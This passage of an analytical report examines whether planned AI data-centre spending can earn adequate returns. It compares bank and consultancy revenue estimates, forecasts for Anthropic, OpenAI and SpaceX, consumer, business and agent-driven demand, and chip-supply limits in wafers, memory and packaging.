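Goldman and Morgan Stanley both put costs at about $7.6 billion per gigawatt a year, including depreciation, but they differ on revenue. In Morgan Stanley's rental model, an owner breaks even at about $2.80 per chip-hour and reaches Goldman's target at about $4.30. Google is paying SpaceX about $11.50. At today's prices, which reflect scarce capacity, an owner would easily beat the target, but at $3 it would barely cover its costs.

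Rents in 2028 to 2030 matter far more than rents now. Goldman says current prices are well above its long-run assumption, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026). Morgan Stanley's forecast of $319 billion in revenue for SpaceX in 2030 also seems to assume much lower rents. Nextbigfuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* subtracts $120 billion for SpaceX's Starlink internet service and calculates that less than $12 billion would be left for each of the company's 16 GW.

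Owners also have to find customers for the capacity. Goldman assumes that companies use 60% of it in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. At 60%, owners have to earn $19.3 billion from each gigawatt in use to average $11.6 billion per gigawatt across all their capacity.

Morgan Stanley's 31% return on chip rental isn't directly comparable with Goldman's 15%, because Morgan Stanley's figure uses the full cost of the data centre, about $39 billion per gigawatt. Goldman's comparable figure is 7.5%. Morgan Stanley also leaves out some staff and research costs, and warns that cloud companies will report lower margins than its model shows.

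A bigger problem with using the rental model for the whole industry is that the price one gigawatt can earn while capacity is scarce is a poor guide to what many more could earn together. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers to grow from 36 GW in 2025 to 144 GW in 2028. If each of the 108 new gigawatts earned $22.9 billion a year, together they would bring in about $2.5 trillion a year. Morgan Stanley forecasts that businesses will spend $812 billion on AI in 2027. The comparison is inexact, because some of the new capacity will be used for consumer services, advertising or training models, and cheaper custom chips may command lower rents.

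SemiAnalysis's $100 billion figure has a similar limitation, because it applies only to computers that do nothing except answer paying customers. A lab that earned $100 billion from $12 billion of computing would make more than $8 per dollar spent. Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar in the third quarter of 2026, when its computing bill also included the development of new models.

### The estimates in the same units

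Cahn's $1.5 trillion is revenue over the equipment's lifetime and Bain's $6 trillion is revenue per year, but the two can be compared if spending stays level. If equipment lasts five years, the industry's revenue in any year comes from five years of purchases, each contributing a fifth of its lifetime revenue. One year's revenue for the industry therefore equals the lifetime revenue from one year's capex.

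This lets us express each method as a revenue multiple, the lifetime revenue it requires per dollar of capex. Goldman's is 1.4, because $474 billion a year for five years is $2.37 trillion, on capex of $1.73 trillion. Cahn's is 2 and Bain's is 4. These multiples are our rough conversions, not figures the sources published. The last column applies each multiple to the capex that Bain expects in 2031.

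| Method | Whose revenue | Revenue multiple | Yearly revenue for $1.5 trillion of yearly capex |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Goldman | Data-centre owners | 1.4 | $2.1 trillion |
| Cahn | End customers' payments | 2 | $3 trillion |
| Goldman, converted | End customers' payments | 2.4 | $3.6 trillion |
| Bain | The AI industry | 4 | $6 trillion |

The converted row is needed because Goldman counts what cloud companies receive, and AI labs have to charge their own customers more than that. Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. The share is nearly the same in Morgan Stanley's models, at 57% ($22.9 billion in rent out of the $40.5 billion that a lab earns on rented computers). Dividing Goldman's multiple by 0.58 gives the converted multiple of 2.4.

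Cahn's multiple looks too low on this comparison, even though he is known as a sceptic. If customers pay $2 for each dollar of capex and the cloud company takes $1.37 of that to meet Goldman's target, the lab is left with 63 cents. Computing would then cost the lab 69% of its revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter with computing at 58% of revenue. Cahn's multiple is more reasonable for Google or Meta, which run their own models in their own data centres and don't pay another company's margin. The multiple of 2.4 is too high for them, but it is too low where an application company adds its own margin on top of a lab's.

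The last column also assumes that spending has been level for five years. If it instead grows by 14% a year until 2031, the industry will have only 78% as much equipment to pay for. That lowers the converted Goldman figure to $2.8 trillion and Bain's to $4.7 trillion. If investors want a 15% return on everything the companies spend, rather than on Goldman's smaller base, the Goldman figure rises from $2.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion.

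Excluding products that don't exist yet, the revenue sources Bain lists add up to $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion a year, which is enough to meet the lowest of these requirements but well short of the highest. The $3 trillion shortfall in Bain's forecast could therefore be real, or could come mostly from the 25% ratio. Goldman's more detailed cost estimates suggest a much smaller shortfall, but only if investors accept a modest return and the newer markets become as large as Bain hopes. Existing uses alone would bring in $1.8 trillion or less, which falls short of every estimate of the requirement that counts end customers' payments.

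Peter Berezin of BCA Research has suggested that AI may need as much as $10 trillion a year in revenue even if data-centre spending stays at its current level. That is almost 12 times the average yearly capex in Goldman's forecast, and neither bank's cost figures come close to justifying it.

### Goldman's case that the companies can do it

Goldman thinks the 2026–27 spending will earn a good return, and it designed the calculation partly to answer investors who feared negative returns. It says the hyperscalers almost certainly earn more than 15% on their existing AI investments. It expects cheaper tokens to create new uses for AI, which would keep data centres busy even as prices fall. It also notes that the three largest cloud companies have recently raised some of their prices.

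The companies are even more optimistic. Oracle says its large infrastructure projects eventually earn returns near the top of a 20% to 30% range. SpaceX says it currently recovers its spending on AI computing in about a year, which is plausible at the rent Google pays. Both companies want investors to keep funding them, and their claims mostly describe a period when computing was scarce.

Goldman's best evidence is the backlog of customer contracts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It was worth $1.69 trillion at the end of June 2026, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman calculates that the three companies need about $1 trillion in revenue from 2028 through 2030 to meet its target, or 59% of the backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Google. Goldman calls the comparison conservative because it assumes that the backlog stops growing.

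The comparison is too generous in one respect, because the $1 trillion has to arrive within three years, while the backlog covers every year for which customers have signed. Only half of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases fall due before 2031. If half of the whole backlog also fell due by then, it would bring in about $845 billion, some of it in 2026 and 2027. Part of the backlog also pays for ordinary cloud services, for older data centres or for new ones that the companies won't build until 2028 or later. Much of the value of existing contracts depends on a few AI labs. These contracts would cover a good deal less than the full target, so the companies need new customers or larger orders.

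Goldman also leaves out leases, data centres financed through separate companies, and computing that the six companies license from others. 赵 cites an estimate of about $3 trillion for such commitments across the AI industry. Adding all of that to Goldman's $1.73 trillion would be wrong, because one company's commitment may be a payment to another. But a hyperscaler that rents a data centre still needs revenue to pay the rent.

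The largest omission is spending after 2027. Goldman expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion from 2028 through 2030, or $1.38 trillion a year. At the ratio it uses for 2026 and 2027, that would require a further $3.4 trillion in revenue over three years. If spending then stayed at $1.38 trillion a year, data-centre owners would eventually need about $1.9 trillion in revenue a year, four times the $474 billion that pays for 2026 and 2027.

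## Are there enough customers to meet the AI companies' revenue targets?

Forecasts put the combined 2030 revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business at $1.36 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI account for just over $1 trillion of that, nearly ten times their annualized third-quarter revenue. Whether the forecasts can all come true depends on how much businesses, consumers and advertisers will pay.

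### Adding up the targets for 2030

None of the 2030 figures comes from a securities filing. They reached the public through the press, and only OpenAI's is the company's own.

| Company | 2026 revenue, expected ($ billion) | 2030 revenue, forecast ($ billion) | Who made the 2030 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 52 | 685 | Goldman Sachs |
| OpenAI | 36 | 350 | OpenAI |
| SpaceX's AI business | – | 322 | Wall Street analysts |
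| **Total** | | **1,357** | |

Goldman expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026). Its 2026 forecast of $52 billion looks safe. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it will meet the forecast if revenue in the fourth quarter is about 10% higher than in the third.

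The later years deserve more suspicion because Goldman gave these figures to a prospective investor while helping to sell Anthropic's shares. As SpaceX's lead underwriter, Goldman also told a potential investor that the company's AI revenue would grow about 100-fold by 2030 (Moadel, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Predicts SpaceX Revenue Will Surge 100X By 2030*). That matches the $322 billion forecast in *Wall Street Projects SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) AI Revenue To Hit $322 Billion By 2030* (Scott, 2026). Goldman's forecasts for these two clients add up to about $1 trillion in revenue.

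Anthropic reportedly forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, as Stanciuc notes. That is lower than the figure of about $245 billion that steady growth between Goldman's figures for 2027 and 2029 would give. If Anthropic met its forecast and then grew by 50% a year, its revenue would be about $440 billion in 2030.

Analysts disagree even more about SpaceX. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $319 billion is for the whole company, and subtracting Starlink leaves less than $200 billion for AI and everything else. Adding SpaceX's forecast to Anthropic's also counts some money twice, because SpaceX's best AI customers are its competitors, as Lange (2026) describes in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*. If half of SpaceX's $322 billion were rent from Anthropic, the three companies would need about $1.2 trillion from everyone else. (Anthropic's current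 contract with SpaceX ends in May 2029, so SpaceX can't count on any of that rent in 2030.)

OpenAI's target for 2027 is $105 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse: ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). EconoTimes's *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) points out that it isn't clear whether this means revenue for the whole year or a run rate. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, so it would only have to double to finish 2027 at a run rate of $105 billion. To earn $105 billion over the whole year with steady growth, it would have to finish the year at a run rate of about $190 billion.

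OpenAI's plan for $840 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030 fits better if the $105 billion is a run rate at the end of 2027 rather than revenue for the full year. If OpenAI earns $105 billion during 2027, the plan leaves $349 billion for 2028 and 2029 together, and growth would have to speed up at some point to reach $350 billion in 2030. A year-end run rate of $105 billion means revenue of about $74 billion in 2027. That leaves $380 billion for the next two years, so growth can slow gradually, as it usually does.

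The same calculation can be used to check two older projections that still circulate, which put 2029 revenue at $184 billion for OpenAI and $174 billion for Anthropic. People sometimes quote their total as a 2030 figure, and OpenAI's projection also appears as $284 billion. Neither OpenAI figure fits the company's current plan. Revenue would have to almost triple in 2029 to reach $284 billion, while reaching $184 billion would mean growth of at most 12% that year and then nearly doubling in 2030. Anthropic now expects more than $174 billion in 2028.

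Meeting the targets would not by itself pay for all the expected data centres. Goldman expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by 2030, or 58% of its revenue, the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI spends the same share, the two labs will together pay about $600 billion a year. That is more than the $474 billion a year that Goldman estimates is needed to pay for the data centres of 2026 and 2027. But it is less than a third of the $1.9 trillion that owners will eventually need if they keep spending as Goldman expects.

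### Has any company grown this fast?

In October 2025, Epoch AI called OpenAI's projected revenue growth unprecedented. At the time, OpenAI expected $60 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in 2030. It has since raised both targets.

OpenAI's revenue has so far grown faster than doubters of its earlier projections expected. In April 2025 it was projecting revenue of $129 billion for 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called this fantasy because revenue would have to double every year for five years. At that rate, OpenAI would have earned about $16 billion in 2026, but it earned more than that in the second and third quarters alone.

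Anthropic grew even faster. Its revenue rose 12-fold in 2025 (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), and Goldman's figure for 2026 implies another 11-fold rise. The table compares the 2030 forecasts with three companies that grew very fast from a similar or smaller size.

| Company | Start ($ billion) | End ($ billion) | Growth | Years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
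| Google | 55.5 (2013) | 307 (2023) | 5.5-fold | 10 |
| Meta | 12.5 (2014) | 118 (2021) | 9.4-fold | 7 |
| Nvidia | 27 (year to January 2023) | 375 (annual rate, late 2026) | 14-fold | about 4 |
| OpenAI, own target | 36 (2026) | 350 (2030) | 9.7-fold | 4 |
| Anthropic, Goldman's forecast | 52 (2026) | 685 (2030) | 13-fold | 4 |

Nvidia's end figure is Cahn's estimate and covers only its data-centre sales. If he is right, Nvidia has already grown about as fast as Goldman expects Anthropic to grow, although it started from half the size. But Nvidia's growth came from the same AI boom. A few very rich companies bought its chips before they knew whether their own customers would pay to use them, so Nvidia's sales are poor evidence that those customers exist.

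Growth has slowed at both labs. Anthropic's revenue rose by 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that growth is probably picking up again. Goldman's forecast of 2.6-fold growth in 2027 doesn't require it to, because 47% a quarter compounds to almost fivefold a year.

OpenAI's slowdown is more serious. In October it tried to reassure investors with a new run-rate target (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). The target was $70 billion by the end of the year, up from nearly $50 billion in September (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The run rate was still about $50 billion in November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About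 $50 Billion Through November*). To reach the target, the run rate would have to grow by about 40% in December.

OpenAI will probably miss its 2026 forecast as well. At its November pace, it would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. To reach $36 billion for the year, it would then need to have earned $6.8 billion in the first quarter, slightly more than in the second.

Anthropic buys less computing than its growth trend would justify, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, he said, it would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. But if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The first part of his extrapolation has held up well, since Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion at the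 end of October.

### What consumers would have to pay

Subscription revenue is the number of users times the share who pay times the price. Blake reports that businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That means consumers are paying OpenAI less than $20 billion a year.

ChatGPT had about 905 million weekly users in early 2026. In *'Overstretched' valuations, and Anthropic growing 50% in a few weeks* (2026), an investor who writes as Harry at Root Logic expects ChatGPT to have 200 million paying users by 2030, four times as many as now. That implies about 50 million paying users today, or 5.5% of weekly users. At his figure of $25 a month, those 50 million would pay $15 billion a year, which fits what OpenAI reports.

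Suppose consumers still supply half of OpenAI's revenue in 2030. They would then have to bring in $175 billion.

| Weekly users | Share who pay | Price per year | Revenue ($ billion a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 905 million (early 2026) | 5.5% | $300 | 15 |
| 1.8 billion | 5.5% | $300 | 30 |
| 3 billion | 10% | $300 | 90 |
| 3 billion | 20% | $300 | 180 |

More users alone can't close the gap, because if the paying share stayed at 5.5%, OpenAI would need more than 10 billion of them. New users have also been harder to get than OpenAI expected. It had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. Many people who don't yet use ChatGPT live in poorer countries, where few will pay $300 a year, so the paying share and the average price could both fall as the number of users rises.

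Advertising could make up much of the difference. In the third row of the table, 2.7 billion people use ChatGPT without paying. If advertisers paid about $31 a year to reach each of them, OpenAI would get the missing $85 billion. That is about 9% of the $986 billion that GroupM expects the world to spend on digital advertising in 2029. OpenAI could plausibly win that much, but much of it would otherwise go to Google and Meta, which are also counting on advertising to help pay for their data centres.

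Goldman's forecast for Anthropic's consumer revenue is harder to believe. It expects Anthropic to earn about $100 billion in 2030 from customers other than businesses. If they are all consumers paying $300 a year, Anthropic would need 333 million subscribers. Its app had about 12.5 million monthly users in February 2026. Root Logic, which is otherwise very optimistic about Anthropic, expects 100 million subscribers and $30 billion. But using Root Logic's $30 billion instead would lower Goldman's total revenue forecast for Anthropic by only a tenth.

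### How many businesses use AI, and how much do they spend?

Goldman expects businesses to pay Anthropic $586 billion in 2030. If businesses also supply half of OpenAI's revenue target, the two labs would need $761 billion from them. That is 54% to 76% of the total AI sales to businesses that Bain expects in 2031.

Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. In a survey that year by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI.

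Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who answers the surveys. An official survey counts a bakery with ten employees the same as a bank with 100,000, and there are far more small firms than large ones. Among EU firms with at least 250 employees, Eurostat's figure was 55%. Many of McKinsey's respondents work for very large companies, where at least one department is likely to be using AI. People who use AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

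Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, which leaves out firms that tried it once and stopped. Its estimate of AI use jumped in late 2025 when it began asking about AI in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services.

Official surveys are the better guide to how many firms use AI, but neither they nor the other surveys measure spending, which varies widely between firms. Businesses account for more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

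The surveys suggest that growth from new customers is limited. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns roughly $54 billion a year from businesses, and Goldman's forecast requires nearly 11 times as much. If 55% of large firms everywhere use AI, as in Europe, then universal adoption would multiply the number of large customers by only 1.8. To meet the forecast, each would have to spend six times as much as now, unless Anthropic took customers from its rivals.

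Some large customers are already having trouble justifying what they spend on AI. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he couldn't yet link AI use to more useful features for customers. Uber may be close to the most it is willing to spend, or it may have set the budget before its engineers had found much use for AI. Anthropic's sales still grew 47% from the second quarter to the third.

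### Splitting the gains

Analysts regard Anthropic's claimed addressable market of more than $30 trillion as marketing as much as mathematics, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*. Uber once claimed a market of $6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*), and its 2024 revenue was $44 billion, or 0.7% of that. At the same share of its own claimed market, Anthropic would earn $220 billion, though one company's record is weak evidence for such an estimate.

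Epoch AI has used a more informative calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

- the part of world GDP that comes from tasks AI can help with
- how much more productive AI makes people at those tasks
- the share of the gain that AI sellers keep

In Epoch's example, AI helps with tasks that produce 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, or $22 trillion. It raises productivity in those tasks by 10%, which is worth $2.2 trillion. AI sellers keep a tenth of the gain, so AI revenue is $220 billion a year. Customers keep the rest as profit or pass it on to their own customers through lower prices.

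Customers already pay between $146 billion and $209 billion a year for AI. If Epoch's inputs were right, the market would be nearly full and growth would soon stop. But those inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, so the table shows how they would have to change to reach two larger totals. The first is about $1 trillion, roughly the combined 2030 revenue forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is the $6 trillion that Bain says the industry needs by 2031.

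| Change from Epoch's example | Share of GDP affected | Productivity gain | Sellers' share of the gain | AI revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10% | $220 billion |
| More tasks | 91% | 10% | 10% | $1 trillion |
| Larger gain | 20% | 45% | 10% | $1 trillion |
| Larger share for sellers | 20% | 10% | 45% | $1 trillion |
| All three | 32% | 17% | 17% | $1 trillion |
| Much larger gain | 20% | 273% | 10% | $6 trillion |
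| All three, by more | 60% | 30% | 30% | $5.9 trillion |

Reaching $1 trillion by raising only one input would require a large increase, but moderate increases in all three would be enough. In that case, AI would raise world output by about 5%, which is a large effect for four years but not impossible.

Reaching $6 trillion is much harder. Extending AI to every task in the economy would, on its own, yield only $1.1 trillion, and letting sellers keep the whole gain would, on its own, yield only $2.2 trillion. If all three inputs tripled, AI would add about $20 trillion to yearly output, or 18% of the economy in Epoch's example. Meeting Bain's requirement would therefore take a much larger change to the economy than meeting the labs' own targets.

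The calculation leaves out revenue that AI companies take from other sellers, such as advertising that moves from Google to ChatGPT. Consumers also pay for AI that they use for fun or companionship, and little of that shows up as productivity. If half of OpenAI's 2030 revenue comes from advertising and consumer subscriptions, those sources make up about a quarter of the labs' combined total, and productivity gains would have to support roughly $760 billion rather than $1 trillion.

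The share of the gain that goes to sellers is the hardest input to estimate. The application company, the lab and the owner of the data centre all have to be paid from it, so a tenth is not obviously too high. But a customer who can choose among several equally good models won't give up 45% of the gain for long.

### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Competition and better technology are quickly lowering prices. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, companies selling a fixed capability have to sell about 13 times as much as the year before to keep their revenue the same, and 26 times as much to double it.

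Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 to have AI review 1,000 contracts, and a year later the same work costs $77. The firm would have to review about 13,000 contracts to spend $1,000 again, and it doesn't have that many. If it wants nothing else from AI, the seller loses 92% of its revenue from that customer. The seller can keep the revenue if the firm switches to a newer model that reviews contracts and also negotiates changes to them, still for $1 each.

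AI labs have increased revenue mostly in the second way, by selling better models. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in 2025. If its prices for a given capability fell at Epoch's rate, its customers bought about 150 times as much AI as the year before, measured at constant capability. If prices keep falling at that rate, AI revenue will grow as Goldman expects from 2026 to 2030 only if customers buy about 25 times as much each year as the year before, or roughly 380,000 times as much in 2030 as in 2026.

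That resembles the forecasts of internet traffic that led telecoms companies to lay too much fibre. Engineers could count that traffic, and it grew much more slowly than forecast. By contrast, AI use measured at constant capability does seem to have grown this fast, because one good answer from a new model can replace an enormous number of attempts by an old one. The main uncertainty is whether customers will keep finding work for which last year's model isn't good enough. Once a cheap model reviews contracts as well as a firm needs, a better one is worth little extra for that job.

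Epoch's rate may also overstate how fast customers' bills shrink. A company whose engineers have built their work around one lab's model may not switch to the cheapest model with the same benchmark score. Root Logic reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers rose from 38% to 70% in a year while its revenue grew fivefold. Anthropic therefore kept part of the savings from lower serving costs instead of passing them all on.

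### Paying for agents instead of workers

The best argument that past adoption is a poor guide to 2030 is that customers are starting to buy agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, rather than just chatbots that help employees work faster. An agent can do work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do, and companies spend far more on pay than on software.

There is already evidence for this in coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched publicly in May 2025 and reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026. Blake attributes OpenAI's business revenue growth partly to agentic coding tools. Surveys that count firms using AI would have missed most of this growth, because a firm that moves from a few chatbot subscriptions to hundreds of coding agents counts as one user both before and after.

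Root Logic uses this argument to forecast revenue of $600 billion for Anthropic in 2030, a little below Goldman's figure.

| Source of revenue | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---:|
| Consumers | 100 million subscribers at $300 a year | 30 |
| Software engineering | $3 trillion of pay × 20% of the work × 30% of the human cost | 180 |
| Other office work | $27 trillion of pay × 10% of the work × 30% of the human cost × Anthropic's 35% share | 300 |
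| Everything else | none | 90 |

The third row comes to $283 billion, which he rounds up. The second row is more ambitious than it looks, because the 20% is the share of all software engineering that goes to Claude alone, not to AI as a whole. If Anthropic has 35% of that market too, AI has to do 57% of the world's software engineering by 2030. But he overstates how fast Claude Code has to grow. He says 3.5-fold a year, but going from $2.5 billion to $180 billion in four years takes only 2.9-fold annual growth.

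Root Logic says openly that these numbers assume artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) will arrive by 2029. He supports this assumption with forecasts he considers independent, from Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. However, Amodei and Hassabis both run companies that sell AI, and Amodei's is the company whose revenue Root Logic is forecasting.

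He also argues that Anthropic's computing contracts make the revenue almost certain, because without it Anthropic would go bankrupt and its suppliers would have badly misjudged the company. But the contracts show only that Anthropic and its suppliers expect customers to come. Britain's railway companies also signed contracts for lines that never made a profit.

The agent calculation is closer to Epoch's than it seems. If AI does 10% of an office's work, the remaining employees can do the rest and the company saves 10% of its pay bill, much like a 10% productivity gain. Root Logic then assumes sellers get 30% of the saving, while Epoch assumed 10%. His case for much higher revenue therefore depends heavily on whether sellers can charge 30% of what a person costs for an agent.

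AI companies can base an agent's price on the wage of the person it replaces while good agents are scarce. Once several companies sell agents that can do the same job, the price depends on the cost of running them instead. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, a company that charged $30 for $100 worth of work would face competitors charging about $2.30 a year later.

The forecast is very sensitive to the price of AI relative to human labor. Root Logic puts pay for office and engineering work at $30 trillion and Anthropic's market share at 35%. With those figures, if AI is priced at 30% of the human cost, it would have to do 19% of that work by 2030 for businesses to pay Anthropic the $586 billion that Goldman expects. At 10%, it would have to do 56%. At 5%, even doing all of the work would not bring in enough, and the rest would have to come from work that nobody pays a person to do today.

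## Can enough chips be made for the planned data centres?

Chip makers will probably ship enough accelerators in 2026 to fill 23 to 33 GW of data centres, which is close to what the industry plans to build. Chip supply currently limits construction more than anything else. But if output kept growing at its recent rate, chip makers could supply more data centres by 2028 than even an ambitious forecast for the United States would require.

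### Wafers, memory and packaging

An accelerator begins as a silicon wafer at TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the logic dies that do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

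Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the main one later in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By May 2026, wafers had also become one of the tightest limits, according to the CNAS think-tank report *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

Wafers ran short later than packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, while more packaging and memory required new factories.

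Outbidding phone makers for wafers won't meet AI demand for much longer. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. If that growth continued while total advanced capacity grew by 25% a year, AI would need more than half of all advanced wafers by 2029.

TSMC is expanding quickly, but its factories take two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In October, TSMC confirmed record capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026 and said it had nearly 25 construction projects under way (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. Most of TSMC's current spending will therefore add few wafers before 2028. The table also uses estimates from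 Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (2026) and a report by TrendForce (2026).

| Input | Recent capacity | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers, used for Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7 | About 150,000 a month | 180,000 a month by the end of 2026 |
| 2 nm wafers, the newest generation | Customers have booked capacity through 2028 | 100,000 a month by the end of 2026, then about 70% a year to 2028 |
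| CoWoS packaging at TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | 120,000–140,000 a month in 2026 |
| HBM | Makers had sold most of their 2026 supply by April | New factories will take years |

Memory may stay scarce the longest. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and new accelerators need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. Memory makers also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030, whereas TSMC's chief executive said in April that he expected the company to be able to meet demand in 2027.

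Chip makers have good reason to be cautious about adding capacity. During the pandemic, customers worried about shortages ordered more chips than they needed, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with too much capacity. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. Some of that demand may be over-ordering too, so orders placed during a shortage are weak evidence of how many chips customers will eventually use.

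### How many chips fill a gigawatt?

A B300 has a rated power of 1,400 watts, the most it can draw continuously. A data centre also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. To account for these, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of all AI chips by 2.5, a figure based on a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers. That gives 3.5 kilowatts per B300, or about 286,000 chips per gigawatt.

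Other estimates of total power per chip are lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts it at roughly twice the chip's rated power, and Morgan Stanley's estimate of 410,000 GB300 chips per gigawatt implies 1.7 times.

| Allowance for everything in the data centre | Kilowatts per B300 | Chips per GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.7 times the chip's rating | 2.4 | 410,000 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | 357,000 |
| 2.5 times | 3.5 | 286,000 |

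The choice affects how chip supply compares with planned sites, because the more power each chip needs, the fewer chips it takes to fill a gigawatt and the less likely a shortage becomes. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because packaging capacity was limited. Based on the 960-watt rating of a TPU v7, the million chips cut from the forecast would have filled 1.7 to 2.4 GW.

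### A year of chips in gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates quarterly shipments of each type of chip. Multiplying these by each chip's rated power gives about 5.5 GW for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch has cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026), which removes about 0.4 GW from 2025. The fourth-quarter data are incomplete, but if shipments either stayed at their third-quarter level or grew as fast as in the third quarter, the year's total with that reduction is roughly 7.4 GW of rated power, enough to fill 13 to 19 GW of data centres.

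The total computing power of new chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so the power that new chips need grows by about 79% a year (2.5 divided by 1.4 is about 1.79). Applying that growth rate gives 23 to 33 GW for 2026.

Packaging capacity suggests a similar increase. TSMC's average monthly CoWoS capacity was about 54,000 wafers in 2025. If it reaches 130,000 by the end of 2026, the average for 2026 will be about 100,000, or 86% more than in 2025.

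Nvidia's sales point towards the lower half of the range. Cahn expects Nvidia's data-centre sales to reach an annual rate of $375 billion by late 2026. Nvidia earns $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell, so this is 15 GW a year. Nvidia supplied about three-fifths of the rated power in the third quarter of 2025. If that share holds, all chip makers together will be shipping enough chips for about 25 GW a year by the end of 2026, though the total for the year will be lower.

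Counting chips alone can miss growth in computing power and electricity demand. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same number as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the 2026 chips had about two and a half times as much computing power, and if each drew as much power as a TPU v7, they needed more than twice as much electricity.

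### Counting each site once

Adding up companies' plans is harder because the same data centre can appear in both its owner's and its user's plans. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. The safest rule is to count each site under its owner and exclude from a user's total any capacity it rents from another company on the list.

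The table applies this rule to plans for 2026 through 2028. For the four largest hyperscalers, it uses Morgan Stanley's forecast because their announcements cover different periods. SemiAnalysis has argued that SpaceX's plan for 10 GW in 2027 is realistic. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Anthropic has a deal for roughly 3.5 GW of Google chips, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*.

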